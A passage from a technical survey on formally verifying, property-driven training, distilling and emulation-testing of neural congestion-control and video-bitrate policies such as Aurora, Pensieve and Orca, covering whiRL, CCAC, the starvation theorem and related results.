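Suppose a sender on the example link, which carries 100 packets every 40 milliseconds, adjusts its rate once per 40-millisecond interval and aims for a queue of 40 packets. If its latest measurement of the queue, which is one interval old, is below 40, it sends 10 more packets in the next interval. If the measurement is above 40, it sends 10 fewer. Starting from an empty queue and 100 packets per interval, the sender reaches 140 before it receives a measurement above 40. By the time its first cut takes effect, the queue holds 100 packets,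 and it keeps growing until the rate is back at 100. The queue peaks at 160 packets, or 64 milliseconds of delay. The sender then keeps cutting its rate, down to 40 packets per interval, because the measured queue is still too long, and the link runs partly idle while the rate recovers. The cycle repeats every 20 intervals and wastes 10% of the link's capacity, even though each decision on its own passes the check "speed up when the queue is short, slow down when it is long".

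Some researchers studying the loop analyse the neural network exactly but assume very little about the network path, while others describe the path carefully but analyse controllers that fit into a few lines of logic.

### Chaining decisions with whiRL

*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) takes the first approach. Their tool, whiRL, uses Marabou to check several decisions in a row. A state is one complete input to the policy. For their version of Aurora, that is three statistics for each of the last ten intervals, or 30 numbers. The user specifies which states a run may start in, which states may follow each state, and which states count as bad.

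whiRL then places k copies of the policy side by side in one larger neural network and links their inputs through the shared history. If the history covered three intervals and the first copy received latencies of 40, 42 and 45 milliseconds, the second would have to receive 42, 45 and a new value x, and the third 45, x and another new value y. The new values can be anything the user's description of the network permits. Marabou searches for values that satisfy

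I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(x₍ₖ₋₁₎, xₖ) ∧ (B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ)),

where I marks permitted starting states, T permitted transitions and B bad states. In words, the run starts somewhere permitted, takes only permitted steps and passes through at least one bad state. This technique, bounded model checking, says nothing about violations that take more than k steps to develop.

Some properties require that something good eventually happens, such as a rise in the rate while the link has spare capacity. Only an endless run can violate such a property, so whiRL looks for a run that returns to an earlier state without passing through a good one, since the controller could repeat that loop forever. In a two-step loop, for example, the history must alternate between two sets of measurements. This search misses endless runs that never repeat a state. Pensieve can't repeat a state because one of its inputs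 counts down the remaining chunks, so for Pensieve whiRL looks for a series of steps with no good state.

A proof remains valid even if the description of the network permits impossible transitions, as long as it includes every transition that can occur. However, such a description may produce impossible counterexamples, as input ranges that are too wide can. The description used for Aurora requires little more than that successive histories match. It does not include a queue, so it allows latency to fall just after the sender speeds up. The properties partly make up for this by fixing the conditions in advance. "Excellent" conditions mean that, in all ten intervals, latency was steady and within 1% of its minimum and no packets were lost. "Heavy loss" means that the sender sent at least two packets for every one that arrived, with latency still near its minimum, as happens on a link with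 a tiny buffer.

DeepRM, the third system in the study, assigns computing jobs to a cluster.

| System | Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, the rate does not stay constant forever | No violation for k up to 10 | Seconds |
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, the rate eventually rises | Violated at k = 2 | Seconds |
| Aurora | Under heavy loss, the next decision lowers the rate | Violated at k = 1 | Seconds |
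| Aurora | Under lasting heavy loss, the rate eventually falls | No violation for k up to 8, no answer for 9 and 10 | Seconds up to k = 3, hours for 7 and 8, over 24 hours from 9 |
| Pensieve | With fast downloads, not every chunk is of the lowest quality | Violated for every k from 2 to 8 | Seconds to about an hour |
| Pensieve | With slow downloads and a nearly empty buffer, quality does not stay above the lowest | No violation for k from 2 to 8 | Seconds to about an hour |
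| DeepRM | With half the cluster free and five small jobs waiting, it schedules one | Proved | Seconds |
| DeepRM | With the whole cluster free and one large job waiting, it schedules the job | Violated at k = 1 | Seconds |
| DeepRM | With the cluster full and five small or five large jobs waiting, it waits | Violated at k = 1 in both cases | Seconds |

The first Aurora counterexample in the table is worse for an operator than the second, in which the sending rate stayed the same despite heavy, fluctuating loss. In the first, Aurora kept cutting its rate in excellent conditions until it reached the minimum, and stayed there. Although whiRL's description of the network is loose, this run looks physically possible. On a link with spare capacity, sending less leaves latency at its minimum and loss at zero, so Aurora keeps getting the same measurements. A flow in this state would never recover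 after a bad period.

At k = 8, the Pensieve counterexample is a 36-second video in which every chunk after the first has the lowest quality. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the reward's heavy penalty for stalled playback makes Pensieve careful on slow connections and too careful on fast ones. They also checked the Aurora properties after each of seven training episodes. Two properties already held after the first episode and still held at the end. The other two never held, so more training with the same reward would probably not have fixed them.

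The caveats about Verily's results apply here too. Aurora's neural network was a substitute that used ReLUs, and hand-written rules in the real systems may override some of the bad decisions. Eliyahu and colleagues also had Pensieve and DeepRM always take the most probable action.

### From k steps to unlimited runs

A search that finds no loop of up to eight steps does not rule out a longer one. In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) addressed this problem for some properties with whiRL 2.0, which adds a form of mathematical induction. For an "eventually" property, the new tool searches for any k consecutive states, starting anywhere, none of which is good, whether or not they form a loop. If no such series exists, every run must reach a good state within k steps. The tool alternates this search with the older one, raising k until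 it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

whiRL 2.0 proved with k = 5, in about four and a half hours, that Aurora eventually lowers its rate under lasting heavy loss. The proof used five copies of the policy to settle a question that had remained open with eight. But it guarantees only one cut in every five decisions and puts no limit on the other four. If Aurora chose a = 1 four times and a = −1 once, it would satisfy the property while its rate rose by almost 8% every five intervals.

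Amir and colleagues also proved, with k = 2 and within seconds, that Aurora eventually raises its rate in excellent conditions. This contradicts the earlier counterexample from Eliyahu and colleagues, a loop in which Aurora never speeds up in such conditions. Both results can't be true of the same weights and the same property. Amir and colleagues state that they used the earlier formulation, and neither paper explains the difference. Separately trained networks would explain it, but that is a guess. Until someone resolves the conflict, an operator can cite either result only for one particular set of weights, not for Aurora in general.

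whiRL 2.0 extended the Pensieve result too. For a buffer of exactly four seconds and equally slow downloads of all recent chunks, it proved in about 20 minutes that the policy does not choose the highest quality. The proof covers download times from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds, so it leaves out connections on which one chunk is slow and the next fast.

The tool also adds a search for invariants. An invariant is a condition that holds at the start of a run and that no permitted step can break, so it always holds. Finding one is hard in general, so Amir and colleagues look for simple limits, using a binary search in which Marabou checks each candidate. For Aurora in excellent conditions, the search finds an upper limit on how much the policy can cut the rate in one decision. The proof doesn't need to chain steps together, because the limit applies to every input in the range and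 so to every step. But many small cuts, each within the limit, could still bring the rate close to zero.

A similar search found the loss levels at which Aurora reliably slows down. Amir and colleagues repeated it on several copies of Aurora that they had trained on the same data to a similar reward. Some copies failed to slow down only when the highest sending ratio in the history was at least twice the lowest, while for others the absolute level of loss mattered. The copies' average scores did not reveal this difference.

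whiRL 2.0 showed that two of the earlier counterexamples for DeepRM were instances of a general pattern. Whenever the queue holds identical jobs, DeepRM's policy rates scheduling the second job above waiting, no matter how full the cluster is.

### Proofs with a model of the path

None of these proofs includes a queue that fills when the sender sends too much. CCAC (Congestion Control Anxiety Controller) starts from a model of the network path. *Verifying the Performance of Network Control Algorithms* (Arun, 2023) describes it as a way to prove what a controller achieves on any path that meets a short set of constraints.

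*"Solving" Congestion Control*, an overview by the group behind the tool, presents a simplified version of the model. Packets join a queue with room for β packets. A link forwards C packets per second, and every packet then takes a fixed R_m seconds for the rest of the round trip. An adversary may hold each packet for up to D seconds more, but may not change the order. Let l_i be the time at which packet i leaves the link and a_i the time at which its acknowledgement reaches the sender. With q(t) for the number of packets in the queue, the model permits every sequence of events that satisfies

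- q(t) ≤ β
- l_(i+1) ≥ l_i + 1/C
- l_i + R_m ≤ a_i ≤ l_i + R_m + D
- a_i ≤ a_(i+1)

The adversary represents all packet delays not caused by congestion, such as those from a busy operating system or a Wi-Fi router that collects several packets before sending them together. The model assigns no probabilities to these delays, so a proof covers every pattern without requiring anyone to know how often each occurs. With R_m at 40 milliseconds and D at 10, a sender that measures a round trip of 50 milliseconds can't tell whether 25 packets or none are waiting on the example link. CCAC's full model also lets the adversary vary the link's service around a fixed average and choose when to drop packets, within limits, because the simplified version does not represent finite buffers well.

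The user writes the controller and the suspected failure as logical formulas, and an SMT solver looks for a sequence of events that satisfies the model, the controller and the failure together. Arun tried this on additive increase, multiplicative decrease, the rule behind Reno, which adds a packet to the window every round trip and halves the window after a loss. For the example link with a buffer of 200 packets, a simple calculation predicts that the link is always busy and that losses occur only when the window exceeds 300 packets. Arun asked the solver whether a loss could occur with a window of 100 packets or less, given a buffer of the same relative size and jitter of up to one round trip.

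In the counterexample, the path drops packets in two bursts. The sender halves its window after the first burst. It does not halve again after the second, because those losses belong to the same window of data, but it responds by sending a burst of new packets. These cause further losses and another halving, and the sender may end up using only half of the link. Internet standards include safeguards against such bursts of new packets, but they do not prevent this sequence. The rule is decades old and can be written in two lines, which suggests that a learned policy could have many undiscovered flaws.

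CCAC covers only a limited number of time steps on a path with constant capacity. For longer runs, people have to join its results by induction, as Arun did for several controllers. One was a modified version of BBR that provably reaches full use of the link with bounded delay. According to Arun, Meta uses this version for most of its user-facing traffic.

Anup Agarwal, Arun and colleagues then used the verifier to design controllers. Their tool CCmatic, published in 2024, generates candidates and uses CCAC's counterexamples to reject the bad ones until one passes. It produced a controller that limits losses to a constant number of packets per round trip on many paths. They also identified a set of signals that is sufficient under the model, meaning that if any controller can achieve the chosen properties, so can one whose rate depends only on those signals. This offers a useful preliminary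 check for a learned controller, because a policy whose inputs lack one of the signals may be unable to meet a property however long it trains. CCmatic's guarantees apply only to a flow that has the bottleneck to itself.

### The starvation theorem and learned policies

Arun expected to prove next that the modified BBR shares a link fairly. Instead, CCAC returned cases in which one flow took almost all of the link's bandwidth, and small repairs to the controller did not help. These results led to the starvation theorem.

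Delay convergence, which the theorem requires, is defined for a single flow on an ideal path with constant capacity C, a fixed propagation delay and a buffer that never overflows. A controller is delay-convergent if the round-trip time on this path eventually stays between d_min(C) and d_max(C), and if neither d_max(C) nor the width δ(C) = d_max(C) − d_min(C) grows without limit as C increases. If δ_max is an upper bound on the width and jitter can exceed 2δ_max, the ratio between the throughputs of two flows sharing a link can be arbitrarily large.

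Small widths therefore make a controller vulnerable. Vegas, an older hand-written controller that keeps about four packets in the queue, has a width of zero. Four packets of 1,500 bytes add 0.5 milliseconds of delay at a 96 Mbps link and 0.05 milliseconds at a 960 Mbps link, so a Vegas sender that overestimates the queueing delay by 0.45 milliseconds will mistake a 960 Mbps link for a 96 Mbps one. PCC Vivace's width is a twentieth of the empty path's round-trip time, or 2 milliseconds on the example link, so jitter of slightly more than 4 milliseconds is enough for the theorem to apply.

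The theorem guarantees only that a bad network exists, and a particular operator's network may not be one. Extreme ratios require extremely fast links. But Arun measured ratios of about 10 to 1 for BBR, Copa and PCC in simple two-flow experiments, so the effect is large enough to matter in practice.

A learned policy may or may not meet the theorem's conditions. The best evidence concerns Astraea, a congestion controller trained by reinforcement learning. Agarwal, Arun and Seshan (2025), in *Contracts*, fed its neural network many combinations of capacity and delay and recorded the action for each. For every capacity they tried, Astraea left its window unchanged at one delay. A delay-convergent controller with a width near zero behaves this way, but a finite set of queries can't prove that Astraea always settles at that delay.

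Aurora is harder to classify because it draws its actions at random, which keeps the delay varying even on an ideal path, perhaps without a strict upper limit. The theorem as stated might then not apply, but that wouldn't make Aurora much safer, since random rate changes of about 1% don't help a sender distinguish jitter from a queue. With random drawing switched off, someone would have to measure the width of its delay range at many capacities to classify it. Orca bounds delay only if its neural network reliably keeps Cubic from filling the buffer.

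A policy can also fall outside the theorem if it cannot use fast links. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the conflict arises for controllers that must work at arbitrarily high rates. Aurora was trained on links of up to 6 Mbps. A policy that stops increasing its sending rate somewhere above its training range would avoid this form of starvation, but it would waste capacity on faster links.

If a controller meets the conditions, no retraining can produce a proof that starvation never occurs, because the property is false for every set of weights. A failed verification attempt alone would not show this, because a defect in one policy could produce the same result. An operator who knows the theorem can change the requirement instead. One option is to let the delay swing by at least half of the expected jitter, for example by 5 milliseconds on a path with 10 milliseconds of jitter. This removes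 the guarantee of starvation but does not prove fairness. Another option is to limit the range of rates. In the Vegas example, an error of 0.45 milliseconds changes the inferred rate by a factor of 10 at 960 Mbps but only by a factor of 1.9 at 96 Mbps. This option is available on a private network whose fastest link is known, but not to a controller for the whole Internet. Routers can also give each flow its own queue, so that the routers divide the capacity instead of the senders.

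### What a controller gives up to be fair

Starvation is one extreme of a broader trade-off. Senders that share a link need a common signal to work out their fair shares. Agarwal and colleagues call the relation between signal and rate a contract and write it as r = f(s), where s is usually queueing delay or loss and r is the average sending rate. Reno's rate is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the loss rate. For Vegas and the data-centre controller Swift, s is queueing delay, and their rates are proportional to 1/s and 1/s² respectively.

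The choice of f fixes four quantities once the flows have settled. If a measurement is wrong by e, the rate changes by a factor of up to f(s)/f(s + e). If a flow crosses k congested links, it accumulates delay or loss at each and gets a lower rate than flows that cross only one. If n flows share a link, the signal must grow until f(s) falls to 1/n of the capacity. The usable range of s limits the range of rates the controller can support. The table gives worst-case figures calculated from the paper's formulas, assuming an error as large as the smallest usable signal, three congested links, 16 flows and a signal that can vary by a factor of 200.

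| Contract | Change in rate from the error | Disadvantage of the long flow | Growth of the signal with 16 flows | Range of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√s (Reno) | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 256 times | 14 times |
| 1/s (Vegas) | 2 times | 3 times | 16 times | 200 times |
| 1/s² (Swift) | 4 times | 9 times | 4 times | 40,000 times |

A steeper contract keeps congestion low and works over a wide range of rates, but it is more sensitive to errors and less fair to long paths. No contract in the table is best in every column. An operator who wants low delay, tolerance of jitter and equal treatment of long paths may therefore find that no function f provides all three. Routers can ease part of this conflict by reporting the largest delay at any single link instead of leaving senders to measure the sum, but this needs support in the network.

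Astraea is an example of a policy that acquired a bad contract without anyone choosing it. Its rate falls roughly in a straight line as delay rises, and reaches zero at a fixed delay. Suppose the line runs from 100 Mbps at no delay to zero at 40 milliseconds. Flows with a fair share of 2.5 Mbps then settle at 39 milliseconds, and a flow that measures one extra millisecond cuts its rate to zero. In an emulated test with four flows on a 10 Mbps link, the emulator's ordinary timing noise was enough to make Astraea starve some of the flows. This failure occurs at low rates, whereas the starvation theorem concerns high ones. A contract such as 1/s would avoid it because the rate never reaches zero.

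Agarwal and colleagues derived Astraea's contract by fitting a curve to outputs from its neural network, so the contract describes typical behaviour but isn't proven for all inputs. Some controllers have no contract because they give flows different rates under similar signals. Seven of the 15 controllers that the researchers could run in a standard test collection did this, including three versions of PCC, which learns while it runs. The method also assumes that all flows use the same controller, so an operator can't yet use it to check whether a learned controller will leave Cubic flows their share of the bandwidth.

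### A neural policy among several flows

None of these works verifies a neural policy on a CCAC-style path with several competing flows. The whiRL proofs include neither a queue nor a second sender, and CCAC's congestion-control case studies are of hand-written rules. Agarwal and colleagues studied a neural policy with competing flows but did not attempt a proof. Combining the methods is difficult.

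One obstacle is that the proof must handle variables multiplied together, which also hampered the Pensieve checks. In Aurora's loop, the new rate depends on the old rate times the action, and the latency ratio is one measured delay divided by another. An analyst can replace such a product with looser linear bounds, but the looseness accumulates with each step and may allow counterexamples that no real network path could produce.

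Using past measurements also makes the proof harder. A simple rule may need only the current congestion window and queue, but this version of Aurora needs 30 measurements, so an invariant has to describe which queues can occur with which measurement histories. The latency ratio also depends on the lowest latency since the connection began, which a ten-interval history doesn't record.

The number of steps matters even more. Eliyahu and colleagues note that using k copies of a network with n neurons raises the worst-case effort from 2ⁿ to 2^(kn). Their Aurora network has 48 neurons, and the hardest query timed out at nine copies, or 432 neurons. With 40-millisecond intervals, nine decisions cover 0.36 seconds. Directly checking that a flow recovers within ten seconds would need 250 copies and 12,000 neurons. A second flow would double this to 24,000 neurons, and because the two senders would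 decide at different times, the verifier would also have to consider the possible orders of their decisions.

An analyst could try to split the proof into two steps. A verifier for single decisions would first prove that the policy's action always lies between two simple functions of its inputs. A CCAC-style tool would then replace the policy with an adversary that may choose any action between them. If none of the adversary's choices leads to starvation on the permitted paths, the policy can't cause it either, so the long calculation can leave out the neural network. This works only if the two functions are close together, and the steep responses that diffRL found in Aurora and CMARS suggest that they would be too far apart for many existing policies. A designer who wants such a proof would probably have to train the policy from the start to stay between the two functions.

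## Training a controller toward a property

When verification fails, an engineer does not learn how to change the policy's weights, even if the verifier returns a counterexample. The engineer can retrain, perhaps with the counterexample added to the training data, but the new policy may fail the same check elsewhere. To address this, Yang and colleagues put the verifier inside the training loop and reward the policy for coming closer to a proof. They first circulated the method in 2024 as C3, and it appeared at the EuroSys conference in 2026 as *Canopy*.

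### A score instead of a verdict

Canopy starts from Orca, whose neural network multiplies Cubic's proposed window by a factor between a quarter and four. Yang and colleagues base the training reward on how much of the policy's possible output is acceptable. If the reward were 1 for a proved property and 0 otherwise, the network would learn little, because a policy can fail in many more ways than it can pass and nearly every attempt would earn 0.

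As before, their delay property forbids the window from growing when recent delay has been high (0.75 or above) and from shrinking when it has been low (0.25 or below). At each training step, the verifier replaces the recent delays with one of these ranges and leaves the other inputs, such as throughput and loss, at the values the sender just measured. Interval arithmetic then bounds the action a, and Orca's formula converts these bounds into a range of possible windows.

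Suppose the last window was 100 packets, Cubic proposes 100 again, and the verifier finds that a lies between −0.029 and 0.042 whenever delay is high. The new window then lies between 96 and 106 packets, a change of −4 to +6. The property forbids an increase, so only the part from −4 to 0 is acceptable, which is 4 of the interval's 10 units and gives a score of 0.4. An interval entirely within the acceptable range scores 1, and one entirely outside it 0. The verifier scores the low-delay part the same way and averages the two.

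The noise property requires that a 5% error in the measured delay change the window by at most 1%. Its single score is the share of the output range that stays within that limit. The limit is strict, because a 1% change in the window corresponds to a change of about 0.007 in a, which can range from −1 to 1.

Training then maximises a mixed reward,

(1 − λ)R + λR_verifier,

where R is Orca's ordinary reward added up over a run, R_verifier is the sum of the scores, and both sums discount later steps. With λ = 0 the method is ordinary Orca training, and with λ = 1 only the property counts. Yang and colleagues got their best results with λ = 0.25. They had started from a harder problem, which was to find the policy with the highest average reward among those that provably satisfy the property. The mixed reward turns that condition into something like a fine, which the policy can afford to pay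 if breaking the property brings enough throughput.

The score also measures the severity of the worst case imperfectly. If the interval widens from [−4, 6] to [−14, 6], the score rises from 0.4 to 0.7, although the window can still grow by six packets. The intervals [50, 100] and [1, 2] both score 0, so a policy that moves from the first to the second improves greatly without raising its score. Yang and colleagues describe the score as a smooth measure of the distance to a proof, but it changes smoothly only while the interval straddles the limit.

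### Certified slices and certified steps

Yang and colleagues trained the controller by running 256 copies in parallel, each on its own emulated link. Each link had a constant capacity between 6 and 192 Mbps and a round-trip time between 4 and 400 milliseconds. Its buffer could hold twice as much data as can be in transit without queuing, or 200 packets on the example link.

They then tested the controller on 22 traces, which are records of how a link's capacity changes over time. They constructed 18 with sudden, frequent changes and took four from real networks, including commercial mobile ones. At every decision, the verifier divided the input range into 50 slices and tried to prove the property for each. The table shows the average share of slices for which it succeeded and the share of decisions at which it succeeded for all 50. These results are for the delay property in the 2024 version.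 Each range spans the averages for constructed and real traces with small and large buffers.

| Requirement | Slices, trained controller | Slices, Orca | Complete steps, trained controller | Complete steps, Orca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth at high delay | 54–69% | 24–44% | 50–66% | Lower by a factor of 2.2 to 3.6 |
| No cut at low delay | 67–75% | 14–43% | 62–71% | Lower by a factor of 1.8 to 6.5 |

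A second controller, trained on the noise property, had complete proofs at 44–70% of steps in the same version, compared with less than 5% for Orca.

The two measures are surprisingly close, so the trained controller seems to pass either every slice in a step or very few. If failures were scattered evenly over the slices, a controller that passed 69% of them would almost never pass all 50 in the same step. If the upper ends of the two high-delay ranges come from the same tests, the steps with at least one failure passed fewer than a tenth of their slices on average. The outcome in those steps seems to depend mostly on the inputs that the verifier held fixed, or on a Cubic proposal that the neural network failed to correct.

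As Orca trained on its own reward, that reward rose while its verifier score fell, so the policy was getting a higher average reward by satisfying the property less. This is a good reason to include the property in the reward, since more training without it would not have helped.

### The effect on delay and throughput

In the 2024 tests, the controller trained on the delay property had a 95th-percentile queueing delay 7–38% lower than Orca's with small buffers and 29–78% lower with large ones. With small buffers, it also used 0.1% more of the link and lost 18% fewer packets on the constructed traces, and used 5% more and lost 30% fewer on the real ones. Orca had trained only with larger buffers and reacted too slowly when a small one filled up.

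On links with large buffers and rapidly changing capacity, the controller used 7.5% less of the capacity than Orca did. The property pushes the controller to raise its sending rate only once delay has fallen below the lower threshold, so it waits for the queue to drain even though capacity may already have returned. An operator can adjust the balance between delay and utilisation through λ. Raising λ from 0.25 to 0.5 cut delay by 32% and utilisation by 8.2%, and raising it to 0.75 cut them by 42% and 10.1%.

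The noise-trained controller was also less sensitive to measurement errors in use. When Yang and colleagues added random errors of up to 5% to the measured delay, it lost at most 2% of its utilisation, while Orca lost up to 18%. Orca sometimes did better with the errors than without them, because a random error could move it out of a bad state.

Verification slows training. Orca completed 29.6 training rounds a second, while the new method completed 6.2 with the delay range cut into five slices and 3.4 with ten. Using a single slice was faster, at 17.7 rounds a second, but its bounds were so loose that the resulting controller had 88% more delay at the 95th percentile than the one trained with five.

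### Why a partial certificate is not a guarantee

A controller with complete proofs at 66% of steps lacks them for about a third of its decisions. Some of those decisions may still satisfy the property, because interval bounds can be too loose to prove it. But only Orca's own factor-of-four limit constrains the ones that don't, so the worst case is formally the same as before training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not produce a controller that satisfies a property on all inputs. The 2024 title included the phrase "formal certificates", and the later one, *Property-Driven Learning for Congestion Control*, describes the method more accurately.

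Even for a complete step, the verifier checks only whether the window would have stayed level or shrunk if the recent delays had been high and everything else had been as the sender measured it. A proof doesn't cover the same delays combined with a different loss rate or a different proposal from Cubic. The percentages therefore depend on the traces as well as the policy, and calmer traces could raise or lower them without any change to the weights.

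Holding the other inputs fixed also produces implausible combinations. One of those inputs, the smoothed round-trip time, rises when packets queue. If the verifier tests high delay at a moment when the real queue is empty, it combines that delay with a low round-trip time. A proof for this combination doesn't cover moments when the queue is actually long, and the verifier checks such moments only if they occur in the trace.

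The noise property covers only errors proportional to the delay. With 2 milliseconds of queueing delay, a 5% error is 0.1 milliseconds. A wireless link that holds up acknowledgements for 8 milliseconds causes an error 80 times as large. This is the kind of error that leads to starvation, so a controller could satisfy the noise property at every step and still starve.

The delay property may be unfair to the controller's own users. A controller that never sends faster at high delay would tend to hold steady or back off while a competing Cubic flow fills the rest of the buffer. Yang and colleagues tested one flow at a time, so their results don't show how much throughput the controller would lose. They also trained a separate controller for each of the two properties, so it is unclear whether one policy can do well on both. The method can't handle properties of whole sequences, such as recovery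 within ten seconds, because they require a model of the network.

### Building the property into the network's structure

A designer can also choose a kind of policy that is easier to check, such as a smaller neural network. The reduced Pensieve earned nearly the same reward as the original and left far fewer of diffRL's queries unresolved.

Another is a monotone network, whose output can only move in one direction as a chosen input rises. ReLU never decreases, so if every weight on the paths from an input to the output is zero or positive, raising that input can never lower the output. If Orca's network had such weights and took the negative of each queueing delay as input, more delay would never lead to a larger a. This guarantee needs no verifier, and it holds after retraining as long as those weights stay zero or positive.

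The rule against growing at high delay would still need a check, but a much simpler one. Among all delays of 0.75 and above, the action would be largest when every delay is exactly 0.75. For given values of the other inputs, one evaluation of the network would therefore be enough, where the interval method needs 50 slices. However, a monotone policy cannot learn useful exceptions, such as sending more aggressively at high delay because the flow is competing with Cubic.

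### Turning the policy into a decision tree

Distillation uses the freely trained network only to teach a simpler policy, which the operator then deploys. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents Metis, a tool that turns Pensieve into a decision tree. Each branching point compares an input with a threshold, for example by checking whether the buffer holds more than ten seconds of video, and each endpoint, or leaf, gives a bitrate.

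Metis first runs the neural network and records its decisions. A tree trained only to copy these decisions soon makes a small mistake and reaches a situation that the network would have avoided, so the tree has no example to follow. Metis therefore lets the network take over in such situations, records its decisions and retrains the tree, repeating this until the tree stays close to the network's behavior. It also gives more weight to decisions with serious consequences, such as requesting a huge video chunk when the buffer is almost empty, which causes a long stall. This reweighting improved the viewing quality on 73% of the traces.

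The unpruned tree for Pensieve can have up to 1,000 leaves. Meng and colleagues pruned it to 200 and lost less than 0.6% of the performance. Distillation reduced performance by less than 2% for Pensieve and for AuTO, a system that schedules flows in data centres. The trees also reduced decision time by a factor of 27 and resource use by a factor of up to 156, which would be useful on a phone or a network switch even without verification.

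Meng and colleagues wanted policies that people can read, but a tree of this size is also easy to verify. Each leaf covers a box of inputs bounded by the thresholds on the path to it. To check that the tree requests low quality when the buffer is almost empty and downloads are slow, an analyst lists the leaves whose boxes overlap that situation and looks up their bitrates. Comparing two copies of the policy, as diffRL does, means checking at most 200 × 200 = 40,000 pairs of leaves, and each pair only requires comparing the limits of two boxes. Sequences of decisions are harder to verify, because three decisions in a row already allow up to eight million combinations of leaves, and the proof also needs a model of the network.

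If a leaf of the tree gives the wrong bitrate, an engineer can also change that leaf without altering the others. A failed proof about a neural network doesn't allow such a repair. Like Dethise and colleagues before them, Meng and colleagues noticed that Pensieve hardly ever selects some bitrates. By adjusting the tree, they improved average viewing quality by up to 4%.

The reported losses are averages, so they show little about rare states. The tree learned from situations that came up while the controllers ran, and in any other situation it still applies the thresholds it learned from those. A proof can cover situations outside the training data, but it applies only to the tree. An operator who verifies the tree but deploys the original network because it scores 0.6% higher has no proof about the deployed controller.

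### Turning the policy into a short formula

Sharan, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Distillation for Learned TCP Congestion Control*, distil a controller modelled on Aurora by recording the trained network's decisions and searching for a formula that reproduces them. The search starts from random combinations of inputs and operators, keeps the ones that match best, and mutates them. The operators include arithmetic, true-or-false comparisons, and the average slope of a measurement over its recent history, which can show whether latency is rising.

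A single formula did not work well across all network conditions, so Sharan and colleagues grouped the conditions by how well a first policy had performed in them. They then trained a separate neural network for each group and distilled each one into its own formula. While the controller runs, a small classifier compares current measurements with those from training and picks the formula to use. The controller also stores a few facts between decisions, such as whether it is recovering from an overload.

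Sharan and colleagues report that the formulas match and often exceed their teachers' performance in simulation and emulation, and run orders of magnitude faster. If this holds up, replacing a neural network with a readable formula does not reduce average performance. The replacement would also be a step toward proofs about the closed loop, because CCAC works with controllers that fit into a few lines of logic, and a distilled formula is much closer to that than a neural network.

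Short formulas can still be hard to verify. The permitted operators include division, logarithms and tangents, which can produce very large values and which solvers for linear arithmetic can't handle directly. For example, a rule that divided by the latency ratio minus 1 would return 100 times its numerator at a ratio of 1.01 and 1,000 times at 1.001, so a tiny measurement error on an almost empty queue would change the rate drastically. The classifier also needs checking, because a small change in the inputs can switch the controller from one formula to another. And because the controller has a memory, a proof about one decision has to cover every possible state of that memory. A designer who wants a proof could restrict the search to additions, comparisons and slopes, which are all linear, though this might reduce performance somewhat.

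### Choosing among policies by their agreement

Because the initial weights and the order of the examples are random, policies trained with the same method can differ in ways that their average rewards do not reveal, as the copies of Aurora tested with whiRL 2.0 showed. In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) propose choosing among such policies by how far they agree. They argue that good policies tend to act alike in any given situation, while bad ones go wrong in different ways, so a policy that disagrees strongly with most of the others is probably bad. Unlike Canopy, this approach does not require anyone to specify the right behaviour.

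For each pair of policies, the method uses Marabou to search for the largest difference between their outputs on any input in a stated range, with a binary search like the one in whiRL 2.0. A policy's disagreement score is the average of its largest differences from all the others. The method discards the quarter of the policies with the highest scores, recalculates the scores, and repeats until the remaining scores are nearly equal. Sixteen policies make 120 pairs, which are feasible to check for networks as small as Aurora's.

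Amir and colleagues trained more than 100 copies of Aurora and kept 16 that earned a high reward in the training environment. They then considered links with very small buffers on which the sender starts at two to eight times the link's capacity, compared with 0.3 to 1.5 times in training. Simulations showed that only seven of the 16 could cope. The selection method, which did not use these simulations, removed the other nine and ended with the best policy. The first four policies it removed were the four worst, which a random choice would achieve once in 1,820 attempts. The method also succeeded on a new set of policies trained on longer runs.

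Most of the policies here failed, so a simple vote might have favoured the failing ones if they had all made the same mistake. They evidently did not, which supports the hypothesis for this kind of failure. When Amir and colleagues replaced the exhaustive verifier with a faster, gradient-based search, the search often missed the largest differences, and in most cases the method then selected policies that performed poorly.

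Agreement is only indirect evidence of good behaviour, because all the copies were trained with the same reward in the same simulator, and a flaw in either could give them all the same fault. If Pensieve's reward does make it too cautious on fast connections, as Eliyahu and colleagues suspected, independently trained copies would probably share that caution, and the method would keep them. Amir and colleagues also judged success by average reward, so a selected policy may still behave badly in rare states. An operator could use the method to narrow 100 candidates to a few, but would still need written properties to find the mistakes those few share.

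## Tests on emulated networks

Running a controller on an emulated network avoids most of the simplifications that proofs require. A tester can use the original policy at full size, let several senders share a queue, and measure delay and throughput directly. But each run covers only one sequence of events, and the tester's choice of conditions can decide the outcome.

### Simulators, emulators and traces

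A simulator, such as the widely used ns-3, models the sender, the packets and the clock in software. Jay and colleagues wrote their own to train Aurora, using a few hundred lines of Python. It represents each packet as just a sender, a latency and a flag for whether the network dropped it. A simulator can repeat a run exactly, often faster than real time, but it usually runs a re-implementation of the controller instead of the code the operator will deploy.

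An emulator such as Mininet or Mahimahi sends real packets through the operating system's networking code and delays, queues or drops them to imitate a link. It tests the controller's actual program, but two runs of the same test can differ because the senders and the emulated link share a processor. Emulators, like simulators, can also replay a trace from a real network path.

Aurora, which was trained in a simulator, performed poorly on an emulated link with a latency of 1 millisecond because packet processing in the emulator adds about a millisecond of noise that the simulator left out. When the queue is empty, this noise can double Aurora's latency ratio at that latency, but at 40 milliseconds it raises the ratio only from 1 to 1.025.

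### What the tester has to choose

A test has to specify at least the link's capacity, delay and buffer size, the share of packets lost at random, and the competing traffic. Testers usually give the buffer size as a multiple of the bandwidth-delay product, which is the amount of data that fills the path without queueing. The bandwidth-delay product of the example link is 100 packets.

Changing only the buffer size can make the same controller look wasteful, efficient or slow. When Cubic runs alone on the example link, it grows its window until the buffer overflows, then cuts the window to 0.7 of its size.

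| Buffer | Window at the loss | Window after the cut | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 packets (0.2 times the product) | 120 | 84 | The link is partly idle until the window is back at 100 |
| 100 packets (1 times) | 200 | 140 | The link is always busy, with at least 16 milliseconds of queueing delay |
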